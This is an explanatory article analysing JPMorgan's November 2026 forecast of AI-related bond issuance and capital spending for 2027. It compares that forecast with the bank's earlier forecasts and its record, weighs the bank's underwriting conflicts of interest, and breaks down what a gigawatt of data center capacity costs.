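# JPMorgan's November 2026 forecast of $450 billion in AI borrowing and $1.4 trillion in AI capital spending in 2027

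## What did JPMorgan forecast, and what do the numbers cover?

In late November 2026, credit strategists at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, projected that companies would raise $450 billion for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2027 in the public market for high-grade bonds, up from $368 billion in 2026. They expected total AI capital spending to nearly double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, and to level off in 2028. Companies that develop and run AI depend on data centers, large buildings that house specialized chips and the equipment to power and cool them. The biggest technology companies paid for the first wave of data centers mostly with their own cash. In 2025 they began to borrow heavily as well, and the banks that help them borrow now publish forecasts of how much more they will raise.

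Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum led the team. Credit strategists study the market for corporate debt and advise the funds and insurers that buy it. Those clients care how many new bonds are coming because a large supply can lower the price of the bonds they already hold.

JPMorgan sent the note to clients, so everyone else knows it through the press. The earliest account, 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026), is a short item on a Chinese finance site, time-stamped 6:41 a.m. on November 26, when it was still the afternoon of November 25 in New York. The fullest is 东方财富网's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声* (2026), a story by the news service Cailianshe that cites unnamed "media" quoting the bank. In Turkey, Sabah's *Yapay zeka yatırımlarında rekor beklenti! JPMorgan 2028'e dikkat çekti* (2026) appeared the same morning. Both Chinese stories end with the same comparison to forecasts by Goldman Sachs and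 the London firm Entext, and both Cailianshe and Sabah include remarks by Alibaba and Tencent. All three very probably derive from one original story, so their agreement on the figures is worth about as much as a single report, and small differences in their wording may come from translation.

### The terms

Capital spending, or capex, is money a company spends on things it will use for years. In this forecast, that mainly means chips, data centers and power equipment. It doesn't include salaries or electricity bills.

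Most of the spending comes from hyperscalers. The bond manager PIMCO uses the word for massive, general-purpose cloud providers and calls companies that specialize in AI processing neoclouds. Analysts differ on which companies count as hyperscalers. *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout*, from the bank's fund management arm, J.P. Morgan Asset Management, lists Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the usual five.

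A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company receives the money at the start, pays interest on fixed dates and repays the full sum at the end, sometimes decades later. Rating agencies such as S&P Global and Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, or miss a payment. Bonds rated BBB- or above by S&P, or Baa3 or above by Moody's, are investment-grade, also called high-grade. Bonds with lower ratings are high-yield, or junk. Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold little or no high-yield debt. Leveraged finance covers high-yield bonds and loans to companies with ratings in that range. PIMCO places the big hyperscalers in investment grade and finds neoclouds borrowing below it.

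Investors' own judgment of risk also appears in the credit spread, the extra yield that a company's bond pays over a government bond of the same length. The two judgments can differ. In August 2026, according to 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026), Oracle's spread was close to junk levels after S&P lowered its rating, while JPMorgan's analysts kept recommending its bonds.

Securitization turns a stream of payments into bonds. The owner of several data centers might move its leases into a separate company, which sells bonds and repays them from the tenants' rent. In private credit, a fund or an insurer lends directly to the borrower without going through the public markets, and outsiders may never learn the terms.

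Across these markets, J.P. Morgan also separates corporate debt, which a company repays from its whole business and can spend as it likes, from project-level debt, which lenders judge mainly by the cash one project will earn. Its example of project-level debt is the June 2026 financing of Hut 8's Beacon Point data center in Texas. J.P. Morgan was a lead bookrunner on that $4.25 billion deal, one of the banks in charge of placing the debt with investors. The bank therefore earns fees in the market whose growth it forecasts, which gives its strategists a close view of deals in preparation and gives the bank a reason to favor high forecasts.

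The term most likely to mislead is "equity funding", which here covers all the money that companies do not borrow, not just money from selling shares. Most of it is cash from their own operations. Hamid's team listed internal cash flow ($1 trillion) and new equity capital ($400 billion) separately in its June 2026 forecast, according to 金融界's *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026).

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before capital spending, and free cash flow is what remains after it. In June, JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027 and their capital spending to exceed $1.1 trillion that year, according to Fortune's *What bubble* (2026). On those round numbers, their free cash flow would be about minus $200 billion. They would have to cover the shortfall by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on savings.

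### The figures

The two Chinese accounts agree on every number below.

| What JPMorgan projected | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public high-grade bonds for AI | 2026 | $368 billion |
| Public high-grade bonds for AI | 2027 | $450 billion |
| Leveraged finance for AI | 2027 | $65 billion |
| Securitized products for AI | 2027 | $25 to $35 billion |
| Total AI capital spending | 2027 | $1.4 trillion |
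| New data center capacity | 2027 to 2031 | 151 gigawatts (GW) |
| Cost of that capacity | 2027 to 2031 | $7 trillion |
| Equity funding, mostly companies' own cash flow | Next five years | $2.9 trillion |

A gigawatt is one billion watts. The industry measures data centers by the electricity they can draw because floor area is a poor guide to how much computing they do.

High-grade borrowing would rise by $82 billion, or 22%, between 2026 and 2027, while capital spending would nearly double. Press accounts don't give the 2026 figure for capital spending, but it must be somewhat above $700 billion. *Top Market Takeaways*, from the bank's consumer arm, Chase, put the hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending at nearly $791 billion, a consensus of analysts' estimates from early August. A rise from that figure to $1.4 trillion would be 77%. But the two measures only partly overlap, because hyperscalers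 also spend on things besides AI, and other companies also build AI data centers.

It is unclear exactly what the $368 billion covers. 中财网 describes it as this year's high-grade borrowing for AI capital spending, while Sabah describes it as the global bond sales of AI-focused companies in 2026. Sabah's description would cover more borrowing, since these companies can also sell bonds to repay old debt or buy a rival. 中财网's description is more likely to be right, because it makes the 2026 and 2027 figures comparable. With five weeks of the year left, the number may also include an estimate for December.

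### One market among several

JPMorgan's strategists forecast that AI companies will borrow $450 billion in 2027 through public high-grade bonds. They also forecast $65 billion of leveraged finance and $25 to $35 billion of securitized products, which brings the total to between $540 and $550 billion, excluding private credit and ordinary bank loans. The common shorthand that AI companies will borrow $450 billion in 2027 therefore understates the forecast.

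The $450 billion forecast may leave out a large amount of borrowing. The team's June forecast separately listed $1.4 trillion over five years in "alternative capital", money from outside the public markets. That forecast put total debt at about $4.1 trillion, of which bonds, leveraged finance and structured products made up only $2.75 trillion. For the total to add up, nearly all of the alternative capital must be borrowing too. Hamid's team had never presented high-grade bonds as the only source of funding. In their first forecast, covered in Bloomberg's *AI's $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025), the strategists asked how companies would structure their financings "to access every capital market".

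Other published totals for 2026 show how much depends on what the counter includes:

- In Goldman Sachs' *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026), Amanda Lynam counted only the hyperscalers' own debt. They issued $108 billion worldwide in 2025 and had issued $194 billion in 2026 by the time of the interview.
- JPMorgan's analysts, in the August note that 金融界 reported, expected the hyperscalers to sell $317 billion of bonds over the whole of 2026.
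- Hamid and Rosenbaum's figure for high-grade AI bonds in the same year is $368 billion.
- Morgan Stanley expected more than $570 billion of AI-related debt worldwide, according to Japan Herald's *Morgan Stanley sees AI debt issuance more than doubling*.

These totals are compatible because the first covers only a handful of companies for part of a year, while the last includes more borrowers and more kinds of debt.

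JPMorgan's August note is easy to confuse with its November forecast for 2027 because the figures $450 billion and $540 billion come up in both. In August, Erica Spear and colleagues raised a forecast for 2026 from $450 billion to $540 billion. That forecast covers bonds from the whole technology, media and telecommunications sector, so it includes bonds that a telephone company sells to extend its network, whether or not the money has anything to do with AI.

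It is unclear which borrowers the $450 billion covers, since neither Chinese account lists them. JPMorgan has used a wide definition before. In October 2025, Rosenbaum, Spear and others identified 75 companies with close ties to AI, including Oracle, Apple and the electric utility Duke Energy, and found that their debt made up 14% of the high-grade market. Bloomberg reported the total in *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025). That total included all the debt these companies owed, for any purpose, while the November 2026 figure covers new money raised in one year for AI capital spending, so the difference between the two isn't meaningful.

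It is also unclear which bonds count as "public." Some bonds trade in the market but, under a US rule known as 144A, only among large institutions. J.P. Morgan Asset Management notes that Bloomberg's main index of US corporate bonds excludes those that keep this restriction for life, while a broader index includes them. Data center projects can borrow this way, so the total could depend on whether the strategists counted these bonds.

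Borrowing totals leave out some obligations. A company that rents a data center for 15 years owes rent much as it would owe interest, but it has not sold a bond. Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) cited a Moody's report that put the biggest technology companies' off-balance-sheet data center leases at more than half a trillion dollars. The landlord may well borrow against such a lease, and that loan can then be counted in securitized products or private credit as the landlord's debt.

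### Why money raised in 2027 is not money spent in 2027

Companies raise money and spend it at different times, so $450 billion divided by $1.4 trillion, or 32%, is not the share of their 2027 AI spending that they will borrow. Adding the missing markets would not fix this. Most data centers take years to build, and their owners arrange the funding beforehand. According to 东方财富网, much of what companies raise in 2027 is for projects in 2028, while 中财网 says the money is mainly for those projects. Neither gives a percentage. One reason to raise money this way, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Is AI-related debt an issuer problem or a concern*, is that a long bond locks in funding that matches an investment lasting several years and leaves the company's cash free for other uses.

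Suppose a hypothetical project costs $100 million. In 2027 its owner borrows $80 million and sets aside $20 million of its own. Builders then do half the work in 2028 and half in 2029. The project's loan-to-cost ratio, the share of its cost that is borrowed, is 80%. That is a little cautious by current standards, since Fortune reported from JPMorgan's June work that these ratios averaged above 85%.

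| Year | Borrowed | Spent | Borrowed ÷ spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $80 million | $0 | undefined |
| 2028 | $0 | $50 million | 0% |
| 2029 | $0 | $50 million | 0% |
| All three years | $80 million | $100 million | 80% |

No single year gives the right answer. Only the whole life of the project does.

The yearly ratio of borrowing to spending is less extreme when many projects are under way, but while building accelerates it still makes the industry look more indebted than its projects are. Suppose an industry finances one such project in 2025, two in 2026 and three in 2027. In 2027 it borrows $240 million for the three new projects. It spends $150 million that year, $50 million to finish the first project and $100 million on the first half of the two financed in 2026. Borrowing is 160% of spending, although no project borrowed more than 80% of its cost. If the industry then keeps financing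 three projects a year, the distortion fades, and the ratio drops to 96% in 2028 and to the true 80% in 2029.

Leaving out private credit and bank loans makes the borrowed share too low, and in JPMorgan's numbers this second error seems to be the bigger one. The strategists expect the five years of building to cost $7 trillion, of which $2.9 trillion, or 41%, is equity funding. If both figures cover the same projects, companies would borrow the other $4.1 trillion, or 59%. That is far above the 32% from dividing $450 billion by $1.4 trillion, and above the 39% from using all three public channels. The time lag cannot explain the difference, because in a year of fast growth it would make the one-year ratio too high. Either private lenders and banks supply a great deal of the money, or companies borrow more heavily after 2027, or both.

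### Whose $7 trillion?

The $7 trillion is a bank's projection of what an industry will spend. No company has budgeted it, and no government has adopted it as a plan. It adds up the decisions of many companies, most of which have not been made yet and could still change. Alibaba, for example, had a target of more than 20 GW of data centers worldwide, over an eighth of the 151 GW in the forecast, but by late November 2026 it was saying it might lower that target, according to 东方财富网.

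Spread evenly over 2027 to 2031, $7 trillion comes to $1.4 trillion a year, the same as the projected capital spending for 2027. To reach $7 trillion, companies would have to keep spending at the 2027 level, nearly twice that of 2026, for four more years, but would not have to increase it further.

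## How has JPMorgan's forecast changed since 2025, and how accurate was it?

Tarek Hamid's team has published three five-year forecasts of the AI buildout: one on November 10, 2025, one on June 16, 2026, and the current one in late November 2026. Over that year the expected cost rose from about $5.1 trillion to $7 trillion. The share of the cost that companies were expected to borrow rose in June and fell in November.

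In the table, an asterisk marks a figure calculated from the reported numbers and not attributed to the bank in any press account.

| | November 2025 | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2026 to 2030 | Through 2030 | 2027 to 2031 |
| Total cost | $5.1 trillion, possibly up to $7 trillion | $5.5 trillion | $7 trillion |
| New capacity | 122 GW | Not reported | 151 GW |
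| High-grade bonds | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $450 billion in 2027 alone |
| Leveraged finance | $150 billion | $350 billion | $65 billion in 2027 alone |
| Securitized products | Up to $200 billion | $300 billion | $25 to $35 billion in 2027 alone |
| Private credit and other alternative sources | $1.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion | Not reported |
| All debt | $3.25 trillion* | $4.1 trillion | $4.1 trillion* |
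| Equity funding | $1.85 trillion* | $1.4 trillion | $2.9 trillion |

### The forecasts of November 2025 and June 2026

In their first forecast, JPMorgan's strategists estimated that the AI buildout would cost $5 trillion or more. They expected high-grade bonds to supply $1.5 trillion over five years and leveraged finance about $150 billion, Bloomberg reported. Securitizations would add up to $40 billion a year. The strategists thought private credit and perhaps governments could fill the remaining gap of $1.4 trillion. According to *AI infrastructure demands $650 billion in annual revenue for viable returns*, they considered government support more likely if worries about AI and national defense grew. They expected annual funding needs to rise from about $700 billion in 2026 to more than $1.4 trillion by 2030.

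Press accounts of that forecast give no total for companies' own money. Subtracting the other sources from $5.1 trillion leaves about $1.85 trillion, which fits the strategists' remark that the hyperscalers themselves would provide the largest portion. The debt figure in the table includes the whole $1.4 trillion gap as borrowing, so it would be too high if governments helped with anything other than loans.

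The strategists also calculated that a 10% return on the investment would take about $650 billion of revenue a year, or an extra $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. (At the same ratio, a $7 trillion buildout would need about $900 billion a year.) Their biggest fear was a repeat of the telecom boom around 2000, when companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than customers would pay for and many of those companies defaulted.

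By June 2026, lenders had proved more willing to fund AI than JPMorgan's strategists expected. Companies had sold over $300 billion of bonds related to AI and data centers since the first forecast, 金融界 reported. The day before the new note, the chipmaker Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds and drew $85 billion of orders. The strategists raised their estimate of the total cost by $400 billion and their estimate for the three kinds of public-market debt by about $900 billion. As a result, the amount they expected companies to contribute themselves fell from about $1.85 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

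JPMorgan suspected that very profitable companies were borrowing so much while it was easy in order to keep their cash for a downturn in which loans became expensive, according to a June newsflash on 东方财富网. The strategists added that the companies could switch to operating cash flow or the stock market later, once interest rates looked less attractive.

### Between June and November 2026, the whole increase fell on equity

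Subtracting equity funding from the $7 trillion in November's forecast leaves $4.1 trillion of debt, the same as in June's forecast. On these figures, the strategists raised their estimate of the buildout's cost by $1.5 trillion and expected companies to fund all of the increase without borrowing. Forecast equity funding doubled, and the borrowed share of the total fell from 75% to 59%.

This calculation assumes that all money other than equity is debt. We can check it against the reported figures for 2027. If companies raised the 2027 amounts every year for five years, they would borrow $2.25 trillion in high-grade bonds, $325 billion in leveraged finance and $125 to $175 billion in securitized products. The total is $2.7 to $2.75 trillion, in line with the June forecast of $2.75 trillion for the same three markets. To reach $4.1 trillion, private lenders and banks would have to supply about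 $1.4 trillion more, which also matches the June forecast. This makes $4.1 trillion a believable figure for the debt, though the match could be partly luck, since the strategists may not expect every year to look like 2027.

The two forecasts cover different years, however, which exaggerates the rise in cost. The newer one drops 2026 and adds 2031, a more expensive year. If 2026 costs about $700 billion, as the team expected in 2025, and 2031 costs $1.4 trillion, the annual average in the newer forecast, then moving the June forecast forward one year would raise it to $6.2 trillion without any other change. The change in years would therefore account for nearly half of the $1.5 trillion increase.

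The same adjustment makes the change in borrowing look larger. At June's 75% borrowing share, companies would have borrowed about $4.6 trillion of that $6.2 trillion. The debt total stays at $4.1 trillion, so it is roughly $500 billion lower for comparable years.

According to 中财网, the reason is that debt markets are nearing capacity, so hyperscalers with plenty of cash will put in more equity. Events between the two forecasts support this. 金融界 reported that JPMorgan analysts found in August that some hyperscalers' credit spreads had widened by about 15 basis points (0.15 percentage points) after investors absorbed about $75 billion of extra bonds in June and July. By October, Wall Street seemed to be hitting its limit on AI, and financiers had begun to doubt openly whether the spending could pay off, according to *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026).

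But the strategists still expect high-grade borrowing to grow in 2027, so they think the market can absorb some more debt. A borrowed share of 59% is close to the 64% that the November 2025 figures imply. The June forecast looks like the exception, made when credit was unusually easy. The latest forecast mostly returns to the team's original view that hyperscalers would pay for a large part of the buildout themselves.

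A change of definition could also explain some of the shift, though the press accounts don show whether there was one. If the strategists now count purchases they previously left out, such as chips that a hyperscaler buys with its own money, both the total and the equity would rise even if no company changed its plans.

### Why loans covered 85% of project costs but 75% of the total

Two of the June figures seem to conflict. Loan-to-cost ratios averaged 85% or more, yet the strategists expected companies to borrow only 75% of the total. At 85%, the debt would have been $4.7 trillion.

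The likely explanation is that the 85% average covers only projects financed with loans. A data center that a company builds with its own cash is left out of that average, but its cost still counts toward the $5.5 trillion. If all $4.1 trillion of debt went to projects at the 85% ratio, those projects would cost $4.8 trillion, and companies would pay for the remaining $700 billion of building entirely in cash. The real split is messier because much of the debt is ordinary corporate bonds, which are not tied to any project and so have no loan-to-cost ratio.

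The bank and the press use the ratio in ways that support this reading. J.P. Morgan gives a ratio of 95% for one deal, the Beacon Point data center, and calls it the highest ever for a bond of that type. Fortune also refers to individual deals when it mentions that some ratios exceeded 90%. The June newsflash does connect the ratio to the total, saying that the high ratio is helping to push spending to $5.5 trillion. That is compatible with the explanation above, because a company can start more projects with the same cash when lenders cover more of the cost. But no account defines the average, and it could also describe deals in mid-2026, at a level the strategists did not expect to last until 2030.

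### How accurate the forecasts have been

Only one of the forecasts published by Hamid's team can be checked so far. In November 2025 the strategists expected $300 billion of high-grade bonds for AI data centers in 2026. A year later they put the 2026 total at $368 billion. Press accounts suggest the two figures are closely comparable, since both count high-grade bonds that fund AI investment. The forecast was $68 billion, or 18%, below the later figure.

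The forecast missed, but it was reasonably close for a market that was changing so fast. The five big hyperscalers sold $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, against an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to a Bank of America report cited by Quartz (2026). A forecast that extended the older trend would have been far too low. But the strategists wrote after the surge had started, and Meta had sold $30 billion of bonds the month before.

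The team also decides which bonds count as AI bonds, so it is checking its forecast against its own count. Morgan Stanley's count, which includes more kinds of debt, makes $368 billion at least plausible. Morgan Stanley found nearly $236 billion of AI-related borrowing worldwide by May 31, 2026, four times as much as in the same months of 2025, and expected borrowing to speed up in the second half of the year, according to Zawya's *Global AI debt issuance to top $500bln in 2026, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

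JPMorgan published higher numbers in mid-2026, but most of them measure something else. In June the bank expected hyperscalers to sell $150 billion of bonds in the United States and the equivalent of $100 billion abroad, for a total of $250 billion. It also expected about $170 billion from data center and chip companies that Fortune places outside the core high-grade market, which would bring the total to $420 billion. The later figure of $368 billion lies between these totals, so the June forecast could have been too high or too low, depending on whether those companies are included.

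The August figure of $317 billion for hyperscalers seems to include about $85 billion for data center projects, which JPMorgan probably counted in the separate group in June, when its hyperscaler figure was $250 billion. Without those projects, the August figure is $232 billion, slightly less than in June.

Two other series do keep the same scope over time, and in both of them JPMorgan started too low:

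- The bank's strategists first expected technology, media and telecom companies to raise about $400 billion in the high-grade market in 2026, according to Oninvest's *AI boom will lead to record bond offering in 2026*. By August their forecast had reached $540 billion, 35% above the starting point. (The account of the August note doesn't specify high-grade bonds, but the series very probably continues.)
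- J.P. Morgan's estimate of capital spending by the five largest US hyperscalers in 2026 reached $697 billion by the middle of the year, after a rise of $173 billion since January. The January estimate must have been $524 billion, so the bank raised it by a third in about six months.

Part of the August increase came from JPMorgan nearly doubling its forecast of borrowing by technology companies other than hyperscalers, from $78 billion to $146 billion. The report on the note attributes this mainly to Nvidia's bond sale. That sale was $25 billion, little more than a third of the $68 billion change, so JPMorgan must have underestimated other borrowers too.

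The largest revision is to the speed of the buildout. In 2025, JPMorgan's strategists expected yearly funding needs to pass $1.4 trillion by 2030. They now expect capital spending to reach that level in 2027, three years sooner. Their forecast for 2026 was roughly right. They first projected about $700 billion and now expect somewhat more. If the new forecast for 2027 is correct, they underestimated how fast spending would grow after 2026.

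JPMorgan's record covers only one year of a boom, when almost any cautious forecaster would have guessed too low, so the 2026 error is not a reliable basis for adjusting the 2027 forecast. If the $450 billion forecast were too low by the same proportion, companies would borrow about $550 billion. The record also doesn't show whether the team can predict a slowdown, as its 2028 forecast requires. The five-year totals can't be tested until the earliest period ends, at the end of 2030.

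### JPMorgan also earns fees from this debt

JPMorgan arranged $370.4 billion of bond sales worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than any other bank. Its market share was 6.8%, ahead of Bank of America's 5.8%, according to Barnes (2026), in *JP Morgan extends DCM dominance; Goldman and Morgan Stanley climb rankings*. It ranks among the top three in North American high-grade corporate bonds, according to IFR's *North America Investment-Grade Corporate Bond House*. Much of this business is unrelated to AI, but the bank has also had leading roles in prominent AI deals. It was the sole underwriter of $9.6 billion in construction loans for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and in April 2026 it led a $5.25 billion offering by the neocloud CoreWeave. Its bankers also worked on the Beacon Point deal, whose record 95% loan helped raise the ratio that the bank's strategists cited in June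 as a reason to expect more debt.

An underwriter wants companies to issue bonds and investors to buy them, and research from the same bank can encourage both. US brokers have had to follow specific rules on this conflict of interest since the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, adopted Rule 2242 on debt research. Firms must keep written policies to identify and manage such conflicts, including those that arise when analysts deal with people outside the research department, according to the National Law Review. FINRA's *2242. Debt Research Analysts and Debt Research Reports* defines an analyst as anyone primarily responsible for the substance of a debt research report, so the rule can apply to people who call themselves credit strategists.

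The protection is weaker for research that goes only to professionals. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-31* (2015) describes extensive safeguards for retail readers and "broad exemptions" for research distributed only to eligible institutional investors. Many of the provisions on conflicts do not apply to such research, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2015). Hamid's team writes mainly for funds and insurers, so its notes may well be exempt, although press accounts do not mention the exemption. People who read about the forecast in the news may therefore be relying on research that did not have to meet the standard for retail investors.

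This conflict of interest probably matters little for the forecast of bond volumes. A bank that wanted to talk up its market would tend to publish forecasts that turn out too high, and JPMorgan's forecast for 2026 was too low. The incentive is also mixed, because a prediction of heavy supply makes AI bonds look like an important market but can also make investors demand higher yields, which doesn't help the bankers selling them. JPMorgan also wrote in the November 2026 note that debt markets are getting close to their limit and that spending will stop growing in 2028, both of which are bad for the underwriting business.

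The bank's reassurances about credit quality deserve more suspicion. In August its analysts argued that the big technology companies had earned more trust than the market was giving them, and they kept recommending Oracle's bonds. They also expected four new data center financings from Oracle's work with OpenAI, the kind of deal JPMorgan competes to arrange. The analysts may be right about Oracle, but calling a borrower safe directly helps a bank sell that borrower's debt. One year of forecasts about bond volumes cannot show whether the bank's judgments about credit quality are sound.

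Comparing JPMorgan's forecast with those of other large banks does not remove the problem, because Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which publish rival forecasts, are also among the ten largest debt arrangers in Barnes's ranking. Both rose in the ranking in the first half of 2026.

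## Why would 151 gigawatts of data centers cost $7 trillion?

Forecasters estimate data center spending by multiplying the gigawatts that companies will build by the cost of building one. That cost covers the chips with their servers and networking, the building with its cooling, and the power supply. Press accounts of JPMorgan's November 2026 note give only the totals for 2027 to 2031, and $7 trillion for 151 GW works out to about $46 billion per gigawatt. At an even pace, companies would build about 30 GW a year.

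### What one gigawatt costs

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimated the cost of a campus that draws 200 megawatts (MW), a fifth of a gigawatt. Cooling and other overhead take about a sixth of the power, which leaves 167 MW for computers. That is enough for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and other computing equipment brings the total to $5.6 billion. The building adds $2.2 billion and new power infrastructure $0.4 billion. The campus therefore costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

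That gigawatt is the power the whole site draws. Many forecasters count only the power available to the computers, and on that measure the same campus costs $49 billion per gigawatt. Press accounts don't report which measure JPMorgan's strategists used.

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a study from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, uses different unit costs. It assumes each chip draws 3,000 watts and costs $80,500, including its share of the server. It adds $15 million per megawatt for the building and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power. The study's published totals fit these unit costs if capacity means the power the chips draw.

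| Cost per gigawatt | Van Nieuwerburgh, whole site | Van Nieuwerburgh, computers only | Lee and Greenbaum, computers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $28.0 billion | $33.6 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Building and cooling | $11.0 billion | $13.2 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Power supply | $2.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Total | $41.0 billion | $49.2 billion | $44.3 billion |

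JPMorgan's $46 billion per gigawatt is close to other estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost at up to $50 billion, The Information reported, and Citi's analysts also used about $50 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Spending Could Exceed $2.8 Trillion Through 2029*.

Dividing $7 trillion by 151 GW gives about $46 billion per gigawatt, which would be too high if the $7 trillion includes money for data centers that open after 2031. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection for the United States shows that this error can be large. He expects $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032 and 183 GW finished by the end of that period, which would suggest $56 billion per gigawatt. But part of that money pays for another 118 GW that companies finish later. Both Chinese accounts describe the $7 trillion as the cost of the 151 GW, so $46 billion per gigawatt is probably about right.

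In November 2025 the JPMorgan team expected 122 GW to cost at least $5 trillion, or $41 to $42 billion per gigawatt. The total has since risen by $1.9 trillion from the team's $5.1 trillion estimate. About $1.2 trillion of the increase comes from the extra 29 GW, and about $700 billion comes from the higher cost per gigawatt.

More expensive buildings may explain part of the higher unit cost. Lee and Greenbaum put older cloud data centers at roughly $10 million per megawatt and new AI data centers at $15 to $20 million. A rack in an older data center drew 5 to 15 kilowatts and fans could cool it, while racks of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips draw 130 to 200 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. But the new unit cost is within the strategists' original range from 2025, which allowed for a total of up to $7 trillion, or $57 billion per gigawatt.

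### Starting from chip sales gives a similar total

Lee and Greenbaum derived the number of gigawatts from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data center revenue. They assumed that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing, then worked out how many buildings and how much power the chips would need.

In JPMorgan's model, spending on computing is $661 billion in 2027. That buys 8.2 million chips at $80,500 each, which together draw almost 25 GW. Some of the chips go into existing buildings, and the rest need about 20 GW of new data centers, which cost $300 billion. Power for the new sites costs another $50 billion.

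| Year | Computing | Data centers | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $494 billion | $232 billion | $39 billion | $765 billion |
| 2027 | $661 billion | $300 billion | $50 billion | $1,011 billion |
| 2028 | $808 billion | $353 billion | $59 billion | $1,220 billion |
| 2029 | $934 billion | $393 billion | $65 billion | $1,392 billion |
| 2030 | $1,073 billion | $433 billion | $72 billion | $1,579 billion |
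| 2031 | $1,127 billion | $436 billion | $73 billion | $1,636 billion |

The six years add up to $7.6 trillion. The five that JPMorgan's forecast covers add up to about $6.8 trillion, within 3% of the bank's $7 trillion, although Lee and Greenbaum's annual figures start lower and keep rising.

The two totals agree less closely than they seem to because they cover different things. Lee and Greenbaum assume that existing sites will supply 15% of the space needed in 2026 and 30% in 2031, so their figures for 2027 to 2031 imply about 170 GW of chips but only 128 GW of new buildings. Reusing buildings lowers their average cost to about $40 billion per gigawatt of chips. If JPMorgan's 151 GW is all new data centers, its strategists expect 18% more construction than Lee and Greenbaum do, and they may have left out chips that go into older buildings.

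Still, an estimate based on chip sales also comes out near $7 trillion, which is some evidence that the bank's total is consistent with what Nvidia's investors expect. The match does little to show whether those investors are right. Lee and Greenbaum present their work as a set of scenarios, not a forecast, and their revenue estimates date from March 2026.

### Which assumptions matter most

Chips are the largest cost, so the total depends most on their price. If they make up 60% of the $7 trillion, as they do in Lee and Greenbaum's unit costs for a new data center, a 10% change in chip prices would change the total by $420 billion. Doubling the cost of power supply would add slightly less, about $380 billion.

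Chip prices could fall, because production costs are only about a quarter of what Nvidia charges for data center chips (a gross margin of roughly 75%), and large buyers can switch to cheaper custom chips designed for particular tasks. Lower prices would reduce total spending if companies needed a fixed amount of computing, but Lee and Greenbaum think companies currently behave more like buyers who always want more and would spend the savings on additional chips. JPMorgan's method may be more sensitive to falling prices because it fixes capacity at 151 GW, so cheaper chips directly lower the total.

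The cost of the building is the next largest uncertainty. Raising it from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt increases Lee and Greenbaum's six-year bill for data centers from $1.6 trillion to $2.7 trillion. On JPMorgan's 151 GW, every additional million dollars per megawatt would add $151 billion.

Some widely discussed factors barely change the total. Lee and Greenbaum found that it changes only modestly if memory per chip is 25% higher or lower than expected, and they expect the balance between training and running models to affect mainly when the investment pays off.

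They call the useful life of chips the most influential variable, though their own table doesn't quite show that. It keeps chip purchases at $5.1 trillion whether chips last three years or seven. Chip life does change depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the cost of a purchase over the years of its use. In 2031 it is $1,045 billion with a three-year life and $728 billion with a seven-year life. That difference greatly affects reported profits, but chip life changes capital spending only when companies buy replacements, and many of those purchases would come after 2031.

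### Why a data center costs more over its life than it does to build

Buildings last about 20 years and power equipment 25 years or more, while AI chips are usually estimated to last four to six. Chips can fail, but they can also become uneconomic while they still work. Nvidia releases a new generation every year, and if the new chips do much more computing with the same electricity, an operator with limited power may earn more by replacing the old ones.

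At Lee and Greenbaum's unit costs, one new gigawatt costs $44 billion to build, including $27 billion for chips. If the chips last five years, the owner must buy four sets over 20 years, which raises the capital cost to about $125 billion, nearly three times the construction cost. If they last four years, the owner must buy five sets, and the capital cost rises to about $152 billion. These totals exclude electricity and staff, and assume that every set costs the same.

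Spread over the useful life of each part, the chips cost $5.4 billion a year, the building $750 million and the power supply $100 million. Chips therefore make up 86% of the yearly capital cost, compared with 60% of the construction cost. The research group Epoch AI also models a one-gigawatt data center by its annual cost, which is more useful than the construction cost for judging whether revenue covers the spending.

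Replacing the chips in all 151 GW of data centers every five years would cost about $800 billion a year at current prices, not counting new capacity. Companies might spend much less, because older chips can handle less demanding work. Lee and Greenbaum note that rental prices for Nvidia's older A100 and H100 chips suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. But those prices come from a time of severe shortage. If supply catches up with demand, old chips may lose value faster.

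### JPMorgan expects funding to shift from buildings to chips

JPMorgan's Tarek Hamid expected chips to take a growing share of the money, partly because they have to be replaced. In June 2026 he wrote that data center financing would probably stabilize around 2028 while chip financing kept growing into 2030, according to *The AI trade could shift back in Nvidia’s favor. Here’s why*. He thought annual spending on chips could rise from $340 billion in 2026 to about $800 billion in 2030, increasing their share of the total from roughly 50% to 60%. The rest would go to the general infrastructure around the chips, which he called "data center box capex".

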